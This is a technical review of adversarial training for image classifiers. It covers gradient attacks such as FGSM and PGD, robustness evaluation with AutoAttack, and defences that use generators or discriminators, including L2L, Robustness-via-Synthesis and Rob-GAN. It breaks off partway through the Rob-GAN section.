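# Adversarial training with generative models: robustness, training cost and defences that need no adversarial examples

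## Background: adversarial examples, adversarial training and generative models

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. A classifier, usually a neural network, sorts inputs such as photographs into a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. In the standard example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a network recognises a photograph of a panda but labels it a gibbon after a change too faint for a person to notice. In adversarial training, the developer creates such inputs throughout training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly.

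Adversarial training works, but making the adversarial examples usually takes several times more computation than the rest of the training. Since 2017, researchers have tried using generative models, which are networks that produce new images or other data, to reduce this computation, make adversarial training stronger, or do without adversarial examples. The classifier under attack, which the defender wants to protect, is called the *target model*.

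An image reaches the target model as a long list of numbers $x$, one for each pixel and colour channel. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, and the usual rule caps the largest single change:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

This is the ℓ∞ limit, and ε is the perturbation limit. Most experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with ε = 8/255, so each value can change by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Some papers keep pixels on the 0–255 scale and write the same limit as ε = 8. On MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, researchers often allow ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white, so a digit stays readable under much larger changes.

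Goodfellow and colleagues used arithmetic to explain why such small changes do so much damage. Suppose one unit in a network computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. An attacker who moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by $\epsilon m n$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at $\epsilon = 8/255$ the sum rises by about $96m$, although no value moves by more than about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less because its effects mostly cancel. If the weights are all equally large, moving each input by $\epsilon$ in a random direction typically changes the sum by less than $2m$.

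That gap counts against any scheme that trains on random noise in place of adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this as a control on MNIST. Networks trained on noise still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on adversarial examples.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

Anyone who can compute the network's derivatives can find the harmful direction easily. Training relies on a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the network with weights θ does worse on input $x$ with true class $y$. Ordinary training takes the derivative of the loss with respect to θ and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker takes the derivative with respect to $x$, the *input gradient*, and adjusts the image to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

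$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every input value by the full ε, up or down. With ε = 0.25, it made an undefended network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test images.

A single step uses only the slope at the clean image, and the slope changes along the way. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the result so that no pixel strayed more than ε from its original value. They called this the basic iterative method (BIM). Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the field, uses the same update with step size α:

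$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. Implementations also keep the pixels within their valid range. BIM starts at the clean image, with $\delta^{(0)} = 0$, while PGD starts at a random point within the limit. The attacker can restart PGD from several points and keep the best result. Some papers also use "PGD" for the version that starts from zero.

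### Standard adversarial training and its cost

Mądry and colleagues wrote attack and defence as a single problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the limit that increases the loss most. In the outer minimisation, the defender chooses weights that keep the loss under these worst-case perturbations low on average over the data $\mathcal{D}$. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of realistic size, so standard adversarial training approximates it with PGD. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights, replaces the images with the perturbed versions, and updates the weights on those. Each update changes the model being attacked, so the trainer has to run PGD again for the next batch.

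To test whether PGD gets close enough to the true maximum of the loss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network able to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that uses only gradients. At large ε, networks trained on FGSM examples adapted to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and showed no robustness to PGD.

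*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and *robust accuracy* is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack with a stated limit. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8% against 20-step PGD. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports 95.0% and 0.0% for an ordinarily trained network. Adversarial training therefore greatly increased robust accuracy but somewhat reduced clean accuracy, and the network still misclassified more than half the test images under attack.

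Adversarial training also takes more computation. Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, about as much work as an ordinary weight update. An attack of K steps adds K of these pairs of passes to the one that updates the weights, so training takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as usual. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, which multiplies the computation by about 8 and 41. *Fast is better than free* (2020) gives the slowdown as K times, which effectively leaves out the weight update. Both estimates count only passes, while training time in hours also depends on hardware and on how many epochs (full passes through the training data) each method needs.

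### What a generative model can do in a defence

Two kinds of generative model dominate this literature. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into samples, and the discriminator $D$ outputs the probability that a sample is real. Their training is a game with one score:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

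The discriminator's updates raise the score by separating real samples from generated ones, and the generator's updates lower it by making the two harder to separate. People also call this "adversarial training", although an ordinary GAN involves no adversarial examples. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) warn about this overlap in terminology in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*.

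A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to real images in varying amounts. It generates a new image by starting from pure noise and applying its network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time.

A defender can give a generative model four different jobs:

- Producing perturbations. A generator takes in an image and outputs a perturbation in one pass, in place of K gradient steps. The generator needs training of its own, however, and Shafahi and colleagues thought the approach would struggle on ImageNet, a collection of over a million varied photographs.
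- Policing features. A discriminator reads the target model's *logits*, the raw class scores before their conversion into probabilities, and learns to tell whether the input was clean or perturbed. The target model learns to make that impossible, which should push it towards features that perturbations do not disturb. Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2019), in *ZK-GanDef*, built a defence on this idea.
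- Cleaning inputs. A GAN or diffusion model redraws each input before classification, in the hope that the perturbation gets lost on the way. The extra cost then falls on every prediction instead of on training.
- Supplying training data. The model makes additional images, and standard adversarial training runs on them along with the real ones. For CIFAR-10, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, used up to 50 million generated images.

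Adding generated images to the training data does not remove the heavy computation that PGD requires, because every generated image must be attacked too. Huang and colleagues treat adversarial training on diffusion-generated images as the state of the art, so the most successful use of generative models so far still requires that computation.

### Measuring robustness

How well a defence works depends on the attacker's access to the model. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has full access, including to the weights and gradients. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker cannot see the parameters and must either query the model and observe its outputs or build adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope that they transfer to the target. Transferred examples are often effective, but less so than white-box attacks. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with 7-step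 PGD, accuracy fell to 50.0% using the network's own gradients, 64.2% using gradients from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% using gradients from a copy trained only on clean images. A defence tested only against transferred examples can therefore appear much more robust than it is.

Even a white-box attack can overstate a defence's robustness. True robust accuracy is the share of images that stay correctly classified under *every* perturbation within the limit, and *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) notes that checking every perturbation is in general computationally intractable. An attack only searches for an adversarial example, and one may exist even if the search fails. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a stronger attack can tighten it. Certified defences give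 a lower bound through a mathematical guarantee for each input. Tightening the upper bound takes a lot of computation. Doldo and colleagues estimate that one evaluation on ImageNet's test set with the recommended 1,000 PGD steps takes as many passes as 100 epochs of training.

Robust accuracy is also an average, so it can hide very fragile points. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) planted wrong labels on 1% of the training images, all close to a decision boundary, and then trained with PGD. An ordinary attack succeeded on 36.8% of correctly classified images. When they attacked the planted images whose wrong labels the network had learned, 91.1% flipped back to their original class. They chose those images for their weakness, so the 91.1% is not an estimate of everyday risk, but it shows how uneven the protection is.

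A worse problem is *gradient masking*, where an attack fails because the input gradient no longer leads to adversarial examples, even though they still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists three ways a defence can cause this by design: operations with no usable derivative, randomness that scrambles the gradient, and very deep computations that make it vanish or explode. Masking can also arise during training. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) points out that any particular attack only approximates the true worst case, and a model may end up optimised against that attack alone.

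Very large logits are enough to produce the effect. Multiplying all of them by 1,000 changes no decision, but it pushes the probability of the predicted class so close to 1 that the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss rounds to zero. PGD then has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this on a published defence, where merely dividing the logits by a constant brought the attack back to life. Their remedy was a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For an image that the model still classifies correctly, it comes to

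$$\frac{b - a}{a - c}$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the largest, second-largest and third-largest logits. Rescaling changes the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the ratio stays put.

Croce and Hein used this loss in AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning and has become the common measure of robustness. Two of the four use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.

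| Attack | Method | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | Follows the gradient towards any wrong class | 1 run of 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD on DLR | Follows the gradient towards one chosen wrong class | 9 runs of 100 steps, one per class |
| Targeted FAB | Uses gradients to find the smallest perturbation that reaches a chosen wrong class | 9 runs of 100 steps, one per class |
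| Square Attack | Random search that reads only the class scores and uses no gradient | 5,000 queries |

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. A defence that stops one attack may not stop another. On one CIFAR-10 model, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79% to 20%. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test. A fixed set of attacks can miss a weakness specific to one defence, and finding it takes an *adaptive attack*, designed with knowledge of that defence. RobustBench, the public leaderboard built around AutoAttack, excludes defences that depend on randomness or on optimisation at prediction time, because adaptive attacks have often broken them.

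### Three meanings of "zero knowledge"

Liu and colleagues call adversarial training *full-knowledge* if it uses real adversarial examples and *zero-knowledge* if it uses only randomly perturbed inputs, typically images with Gaussian noise added. These terms describe the defender's training data and place no restriction on the attacker. Liu and colleagues tested zero-knowledge defences against white-box attacks.

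Research on detecting adversarial examples uses "zero-knowledge" to describe the attacker instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) defines a "zero-knowledge adversary" as one who attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector is in use, whereas a "perfect-knowledge adversary" knows the detector's parameters and tries to evade both the classifier and the detector at once. Stopping only the unaware attacker is a weak test of a detector. Cryptographers used the term long before either group, for a proof that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else, which is unrelated to training on noise.

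## 2017–2021: Training against a network that generates the perturbations

PGD computes each image's perturbation from scratch, reusing nothing from other images or earlier epochs. Between 2017 and 2021, several groups tried to share that work across images by training a second network, the generator, to output perturbations directly. The two networks train together, with the generator updated to raise the classifier's loss and the classifier updated to lower it. This setup resembles a GAN, with the classifier in place of the discriminator.

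In the formula for standard adversarial training, the attacker picks a separate δ for each image. With a generator $G$, the attacker picks one set of weights φ for all of them:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(\theta,\; x_i + \epsilon\, G_\phi(a_i),\; y_i\big)$$

Here $a_i$ stands for whatever the generator takes as input. In most versions a final tanh layer keeps the outputs between −1 and 1, so no perturbation can exceed ε. On paper this weakens the attacker. A single network cannot produce every possible combination of perturbations, so even a perfect generator causes no more loss than the true worst case:

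$$\max_\phi \sum_i L\big(\theta, x_i + \epsilon\, G_\phi(a_i), y_i\big) \;\le\; \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x_i + \delta, y_i)$$

PGD falls short of the right-hand side too. A generator is worth having if it gets about as close as PGD for less computation.

The methods differ mainly in $a_i$, which can be the input gradient, the image or just random numbers. None of them does without the target model's gradients altogether. To update φ, the trainer applies the chain rule, with $x'_i$ for the perturbed image:

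$$\nabla_\phi L = \epsilon \left(\frac{\partial G_\phi(a_i)}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x'_i, y_i)$$

The last factor is whether the generator receives the input gradient. A generator that doesn't is still trained using the target model's gradients, so "gradient-free" accurately describes only how it produces each perturbation.

Generators can learn to attack a fixed classifier. In *NAG*, Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) trained one to turn ten random numbers into a single perturbation that works on most images, changing each pixel by at most 10 on a 0–255 scale. On ImageNet photographs, these perturbations changed the prediction of one classifier (VGG-F) 94% of the time and of a deeper one (VGG-16) 78% of the time. Training levelled off after 60 to 70 epochs on 10,000 images. Training the generator and classifier together is harder because the classifier changes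 after every batch.

### Generators that take the input gradient

FGSM computes the input gradient and keeps only its signs. Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, replaced the sign rule with a small convolutional network that takes the gradient and outputs a perturbation. Their generator minimises

$$F(x + G(\Delta))_y + c_g \,\|G(\Delta)\|_2^2$$

where $F(\cdot)_y$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class, and Δ is the gradient of that probability with respect to the image. The second term discourages large perturbations but sets no fixed ε. If $c_g$ is too low, the generator produces enormous perturbations, and if it is too high, it produces none. The classifier trains on clean and perturbed images in equal parts, and the two networks take turns, one update each.

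The best-supported result is a gain in clean accuracy. Over 50 runs with a deliberately small classifier, the method raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 77.5% to 80.3%, compared with 78.1% for training on FGSM examples and 78.5% for dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy rose from 44.3% to 50.4%. The evidence on robustness is much weaker, because Lee and colleagues attacked their networks only with a single-step gradient method and never with PGD.

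They also found that training took three to four times as long as FGSM training. FGSM training needs about two pairs of passes per batch, so their method takes the equivalent of six to eight pairs, while 7-step PGD needs eight. Their choice of networks explains much of the training time. The generator kept the full image resolution through all eight of its layers, and one pass through it takes about four times as many multiplications as one pass through their classifier. With a larger classifier, the generator would account for a smaller share of the computation.

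In *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018) aimed to learn the attack algorithm itself, an approach called learning to learn (L2L). They trained a 34-layer wide residual network, a large image classifier, against each of three generators. The first took only the image, and the second also took the input gradient. The third, a two-step version of the second, ran its network twice and recomputed the gradient in between, so it resembled two steps of PGD with a learned update rule. All three generators limited perturbations to ε = 0.031, or about 8/255.

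They tested the results with PGD and with the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which tries to lift a wrong class's logit above the true one. The CIFAR-10 results were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | 100-step PGD | CW | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | – | – | 106.5 |
| PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% | – | – | 1,310.8 |
| L2L, image only | 94.53% | 0.01% | – | – | 293.7 |
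| L2L, image and gradient | 85.84% | 51.17% | 47.72% | 53.5% | 617.5 |
| L2L, two steps | 85.35% | 54.32% | 52.12% | 57.07% | 805.1 |

When the generator was not given the gradient, the classifier trained against it had almost no robustness. With the gradient, L2L appears to beat PGD training in about half the time. The CIFAR-10 results are not directly comparable, however, because Jiang and colleagues took the accuracies for PGD training from Mądry and colleagues, who had used a different set-up. On CIFAR-100 they trained every network themselves, using 10-step PGD for the baseline. Under a 100-step PGD attack, accuracy was 22.06% after PGD training, 26.69% with the gradient-fed generator and 29.75% with the two-step version. Clean accuracy differed by less than two percentage points.

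The two-step generator cut the trained CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 52.71%, compared with 52.12% for 100-step PGD. The learned attack was almost as strong as the hand-designed one, though it used two gradient computations rather than a hundred.

A smaller generator cut the time per epoch from about 620 to 480 seconds, and the classifier trained against the version that took gradients as input kept 53.02% accuracy under 20-step PGD. The CW attack reduced this to 42.72%, so PGD had overstated the classifier's robustness by at least ten points. Jiang and colleagues also combined L2L with adversarial interpolation training, a defence that perturbs each image towards the features of another image and moves part of the label's weight onto the classes other than that second image's. They reported 79.20% accuracy under 100-step PGD, far above anything standard adversarial training had reached.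 Interpolation training alone fell from 75.33% to 67.84% when the attack went from 20 steps to 100, which suggests that short attacks stopped well before finding the worst perturbations. I would not rely much on the combined figure until the defence is tested with a stronger attack.

A larger doubt is whether the L2L results can be reproduced. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, tried to repeat them with the published settings but without the original code, and failed. They then trained L2L with their own settings. The resulting classifier had 88.15% clean accuracy but did worse under most attacks than their own method, which learns a distribution of perturbations around each image instead of a single one. This ranking is weak evidence because researchers have little incentive to tune a rival method well, but the failed reproduction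 is harder to dismiss.

*Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks* (Jang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a related method, usually called L2L-DA. Its generator builds each perturbation over several rounds and adds random noise to its inputs, so that one image yields many different attacks. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (Baytaş and Deb, 2021) lists the method's CIFAR-10 accuracy as 78.91% on clean images, 39.69% under 10-step PGD and 38.39% under 100-step PGD. Accuracy drops only slightly under the longer attack, which is a good sign, but all three figures are well below those reported for L2L. Baytaş and Deb collected the figures from separate papers, so different classifiers may account for part of the gap.

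### Borrowing examples from fixed models

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) considered a jointly trained generator but decided against it because they expected it to need careful tuning to stop one network from overpowering the other.

When any attack is computed on the model in training, the classifier's weights determine both how well it resists the attack and how strong the attack is, so training can lower the loss by weakening the attack. Tramèr and colleagues found this in an ImageNet classifier trained on single-step examples. It misclassified 26.6% of images perturbed with its own gradient, but 36.3% of images perturbed with the gradient of a different, undefended network. Gradients from another network normally produce weaker attacks than the model's own, so the higher error rate was a sign of gradient masking.

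Ensemble adversarial training adds adversarial examples computed on other, already trained classifiers that stay fixed, so the classifier in training cannot affect how strong those examples are. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that a model that withstands these fixed sources has bounded error against a future black-box attacker, provided that attacker is not much stronger on average than the sources. The guarantee does not cover white-box attacks. One of their ImageNet models won the first round of a 2017 defence competition in which the attackers had no access to the models.

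The method needs less computation per batch than standard adversarial training, but Wiyatno and colleagues note that it converges more slowly and ends up slightly less accurate. They add that a single-step attack can still defeat it by making a small random move before computing the gradient.

### Generators that take only the image

Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, took up the option that Tramèr and colleagues had rejected. Their generator receives the image and nothing else, and both networks share one objective:

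$$\min_\theta \max_\phi F(\theta, \phi) = \sum_i \Big[ L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda\, L\big(\theta, x_i + \epsilon\, G_\phi(x_i), y_i\big) \Big]$$

They set λ to 1, which weights clean and perturbed images equally. Their main aim was robustness to black-box attacks. They thought a generator that produces perturbations without using the classifier's weights was a closer model of a black-box attacker than PGD.

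Games of this kind may never settle. Jiang and colleagues give a tiny example in which one player picks $u$ to minimise the product $uv$ and the other picks $v$ to maximise it. Starting from (1, 0) and taking very small steps, the players circle the solution at (0, 0) forever. Wang and Yu dealt with this through gradient regularisation, which adds a penalty to the classifier's objective:

$$F(\theta, \phi_k) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\big\|\nabla_\phi F(\theta, \phi_k)\big\|^2$$

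The penalty is large when a small change to the generator would raise the loss a lot, so it moves the classifier towards weights at which the generator's next update would raise the loss less. In the example, the gradient with respect to $v$ is $u$, so the penalty is $\gamma u^2/2$. This pulls $u$ towards zero, and $u$ and $v$ spiral inwards instead of circling. Wang and Yu used γ = 0.01.

They also found that the classifier tended to overpower the generator. The generator would eventually seem unable to improve, although more updates would have made it stronger. They therefore gave the generator five gradient steps on each batch for every classifier update, and 25 on MNIST.

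For comparison, they trained the same classifier, a small residual network, with 10-step PGD and with a version of ensemble adversarial training. They then attacked each one with its own gradients and with PGD examples made on separately trained copies. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/256, the accuracies were:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | 10-step PGD | PGD from an undefended copy | PGD from a PGD-trained copy | PGD from a generator-trained copy |
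|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.59% | 57.31% | 1.32% | 22.88% | 75.06% | 55.34% |
| PGD | 75.30% | 47.63% | 41.16% | 74.23% | 55.72% | 73.09% |
| Ensemble | 87.17% | 57.91% | 11.35% | 85.19% | 67.41% | 70.98% |
| Generator | 91.08% | 72.81% | 44.28% | 79.48% | 74.04% | 66.74% |

On clean images, the generator-trained classifier is almost as accurate as the undefended one and nearly 16 points more accurate than the PGD-trained one. Under white-box PGD, it beats the PGD-trained classifier by three points. This would be remarkable if it held generally, because standard adversarial training improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

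The generator's advantage over PGD training on CIFAR-10 does not hold generally. With a residual network ten times as wide, PGD training gives higher accuracy under the same attack, 60.15% against 49.55%. It also does better on CIFAR-100 with the wide network, 38.36% against 30.27%, and on MNIST, 92.92% against 87.09%. Training with the generator still gives higher clean accuracy in all three cases, although by less than one point on MNIST. Its advantage on CIFAR-10 seems to depend on a classifier too small for PGD training to work well.

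Ten steps is also a short attack. Switching from FGSM to 10-step PGD lowers the PGD-trained classifier's accuracy by about 6 points and the generator-trained classifier's by about 28. The steeper drop suggests that more steps would reduce the generator-trained classifier's accuracy further, but Wang and Yu did not test longer attacks.

Wang and Yu also trained a new generator against the finished classifier. It cut accuracy from 91.08% to 53.68%, so the classifier had not learned to withstand even the kind of attacker it had trained against. The same test lowered the PGD-trained classifier's accuracy by at most about five points. In another experiment, they varied the generator's size and inputs. The version with 64 filters, nominally the design behind the main result, produced a classifier with 33.38% accuracy under 10-step PGD, compared with the 44.28% reported there. Wang and Yu do not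 explain the gap, but they remark that step sizes and the number of iterations seemed to matter more than the generator's design. At 33.38%, the method would have done worse than PGD training even on the small network.

This sensitivity may also help explain why Jiang and colleagues got 0.01% from an image-only generator. They reported severe instability when they left out the gradient, and did not use Wang and Yu's penalty or extra generator steps. Neither group tested which of these differences mattered.

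Ensemble training protected much better against black-box attacks than white-box ones. It kept 85.19% accuracy on PGD examples from an undefended copy, the best result in that column, but 11.35% under white-box PGD. On MNIST, its white-box accuracy was 0.00%. This was a reduced version of Tramèr and colleagues' method, with all the borrowed examples coming from one undefended model and none from the classifier in training. Across the three sets of PGD examples made on copies, the lowest accuracy was nearly the same for ensemble training (67.41%) and the generator (66.74%). Wang and Yu drew no firm conclusion about whether a fixed or an adapting source of examples protects better against black-box attacks.

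### Generators that take only random noise

Wang and Yu also tried a generator that received random numbers instead of the image. It was a much weaker attacker, leaving a fixed, undefended classifier with 45.27% accuracy, compared with 6.08% for the generator that received the image. But in joint training it produced a slightly more robust classifier, with 35.16% accuracy under 10-step PGD, compared with 33.38% for the image-fed generator.

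Baytaş and Deb's method, Robustness-via-Synthesis, relies on a generator that turns 640 random numbers into a perturbation without using the image, its label or its gradient. They clip the output to between −ε and ε rather than using a tanh layer, which pushed most values to the two extremes and made the perturbations less varied.

The generator does not try to raise the classification loss. It tries to move the classifier's internal representation of the images, meaning the 640 numbers $f(x)$ that the network computes just before its final layer. Baytaş and Deb measure the movement over a whole batch with an optimal-transport distance, the lowest cost of rearranging one set of points into another:

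$$\mathcal{D} = \min_{T} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, \big\|f(x_i) - f(x'_j)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the amount moved from clean image $i$ to perturbed image $j$, and every image sends or receives a fixed share of the total. Training updates the generator to increase $\mathcal{D}$ and the classifier to decrease the sum of $\mathcal{D}$ and the ordinary classification loss on the perturbed images.

During training, the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{D}$ passes back through the classifier to the perturbed image, and from there into the generator's weights. The attack therefore still uses the classifier's derivatives, although the training never computes the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the image.

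Baytaş and Deb tested a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and compared it with standard adversarial training:

| Attack | Robustness-via-Synthesis | Standard adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 94.17% | 87.25% |
| FGSM | 79.99% | 62.64% |
| 7-step PGD | 69.02% | 49.67% |
| 20-step PGD | 57.50% | 45.91% |
| 100-step PGD | 48.62% | 45.29% |
| 20-step CW | 41.21% | 46.99% |
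| 100-step CW | 27.54% | 46.54% |

The new method's robust accuracy is 19 points higher than that of standard adversarial training against 7-step PGD, but 19 points lower against 100-step CW. Standard adversarial training has nearly the same accuracy under every attack from 20-step PGD onwards, which suggests that those attacks have found most of the perturbations that fool it. The new method's accuracy is still falling at the bottom of the table. Since measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, the new method's true figure is at most 27.54%, and a longer attack would probably lower the measured one.

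On CIFAR-100 the method kept 38.25% accuracy under 100-step CW, compared with 22.87% for standard adversarial training. It is odd for a classifier to be more robust with 100 classes than with ten, and it is more likely that the attack worked less well on the CIFAR-100 model. Baytaş and Deb did not use AutoAttack, which had come out the year before.

Their ablations, which change one component at a time, suggest that the generator was not the main source of the robustness. When they removed $\mathcal{D}$ from the classifier's objective but left the generator unchanged, CIFAR-10 accuracy under 20-step PGD dropped from 57.50% to 24.55%. When they kept $\mathcal{D}$ in the classifier's objective but trained the generator on the classification loss, accuracy dropped only to 52.01%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, removing $\mathcal{D}$ from the classifier's objective cut accuracy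 under the same attack from 60.53% to 6.66%. They did not test the full classifier objective with random noise in place of the generator, so the generator's contribution remains unclear.

### Whether generators save time

Keeping the generator up to date takes passes through both networks. Only two of the groups reported training times.

| Method | Generator's input | Input gradients per perturbation | Generator steps per classifier update | Reported training time |
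|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2L, two steps | Image and gradient, twice | 2 | 1 | 7.6 times ordinary training |
| L2L, image and gradient | Image and gradient | 1 | 1 | 5.8 times ordinary training |
| Generative Adversarial Trainer | Gradient | 1 | 1 | 3 to 4 times FGSM training |
| L2L, image only | Image | 0 | 1 | 2.8 times ordinary training |
| Wang and Yu | Image | 0 | 5 (25 on MNIST) | None |
| Robustness-via-Synthesis | Random numbers | 0 | 1 | None |

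How much time L2L saves over PGD depends on the number of PGD steps. The 10-step PGD used for comparison took 12.3 times as long as ordinary training, but PGD with fewer steps would be faster. On CIFAR-100, ordinary training took 106.9 seconds per epoch and 10-step PGD training took 1,354.8, so each PGD step added about 125 seconds. The gradient-fed generator added 516 seconds, equivalent to about four PGD steps, and the two-step version added 718, equivalent to nearly six. Compared with the 7-step training that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, the two versions would save roughly a third and a sixth of the training time. Jiang and colleagues did not train a PGD baseline with four or six steps, so their results do not show whether a generator makes better use of the same computing time.

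Wang and Yu's method probably saves very little computation compared with PGD training. Each of its five generator steps needs a forward and a backward pass through the classifier, and the classifier's own update needs about three more such pairs, for the clean images, the perturbed images and the gradient penalty. The total is about eight pairs, the same as 7-step PGD training, not counting any computation inside the generator. On MNIST, the 25 generator steps alone need 25 pairs, while the 10-step PGD training that gave better white-box robustness needs 11.

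There is a better case that Robustness-via-Synthesis takes little computation, because it uses one generator step per update and its generator is much smaller than the classifier. But it also has to solve the optimal-transport problem for every batch, which Baytaş and Deb did with 100 iterations of an approximate algorithm. They argue that the method is faster than training with iterative attacks, but they give no timings. They trained on CIFAR-10 for 179,000 batches of 64 images, or about 229 epochs, while Jiang and colleagues trained for 100 epochs.

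None of these groups trained a classifier jointly with a generator on ImageNet, where saving computation would matter most, so they did not test Shafahi and colleagues' doubt that the approach would work there.

Other researchers used learned perturbations to cover more kinds of attack. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, trained a noise generator to protect a classifier against several types of perturbation, because running a separate attack for each type during training takes a lot of computation. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, used a generative model that makes changes ranging from fine detail to overall content, rather than altering one fixed aspect of an image. They report better accuracy on clean images as well as robustness to attacks not used in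 training.

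## 2018–2020: Adding a discriminator to classify or detect adversarial inputs

When a generator produces the perturbations, the classifier takes the place of a GAN's discriminator. Other groups add an actual discriminator to the defence, either to help the classifier learn or to reject inputs that look attacked. Their methods all train on PGD examples, so none of them reduces the computation that adversarial training needs. They aim for other benefits, such as better accuracy on new images or detecting attacks that fool the classifier.

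### Rob-GAN: one network as classifier and discriminator

Adversarial training protects the training images much better than new ones. In *Rob-GAN*, Liu and Hsieh (2018) measured the length of the input gradient while they trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD. The gradient settled at a low value around training images but kept growing around test images, so small changes to a test image could still raise the loss sharply. Liu and Hsieh used a GAN to generate more training images, which would cover more of the gaps between the original ones.

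In Rob-GAN, a single network acts as classifier and discriminator. One output gives the probability that an image is real, and the other gives a probability for each class. The generator turns random numbers and a class label into an image. PGD perturbs each real image before the network receives it. With $x'$ for a perturbed real image, $\hat{x}$ for a generated one and $c$ for the class, training uses three quantities:

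$$\mathcal{L}_S = \mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{real}\mid x')] + \mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{generated}\mid \hat{x})]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{C_1} = \mathbb{E}[\log P(c\mid x')], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{C_2} = \mathbb{E}[\log P(c\mid \hat{x})]$$

The discriminator maximises $\mathcal{L}_S + \mathcal{L}_{C_1}$, and the generator maximises $\mathcal{L}_{C_2} - \mathcal{L}_S$. In AC-GAN, the earlier design that Liu and Hsieh modified, both networks maximise $\mathcal{L}_{C_1} + \mathcal{L}_{C_2}$. The discriminator therefore has to classify generated images even when they don't resemble anything, which gives it uninformative gradients.

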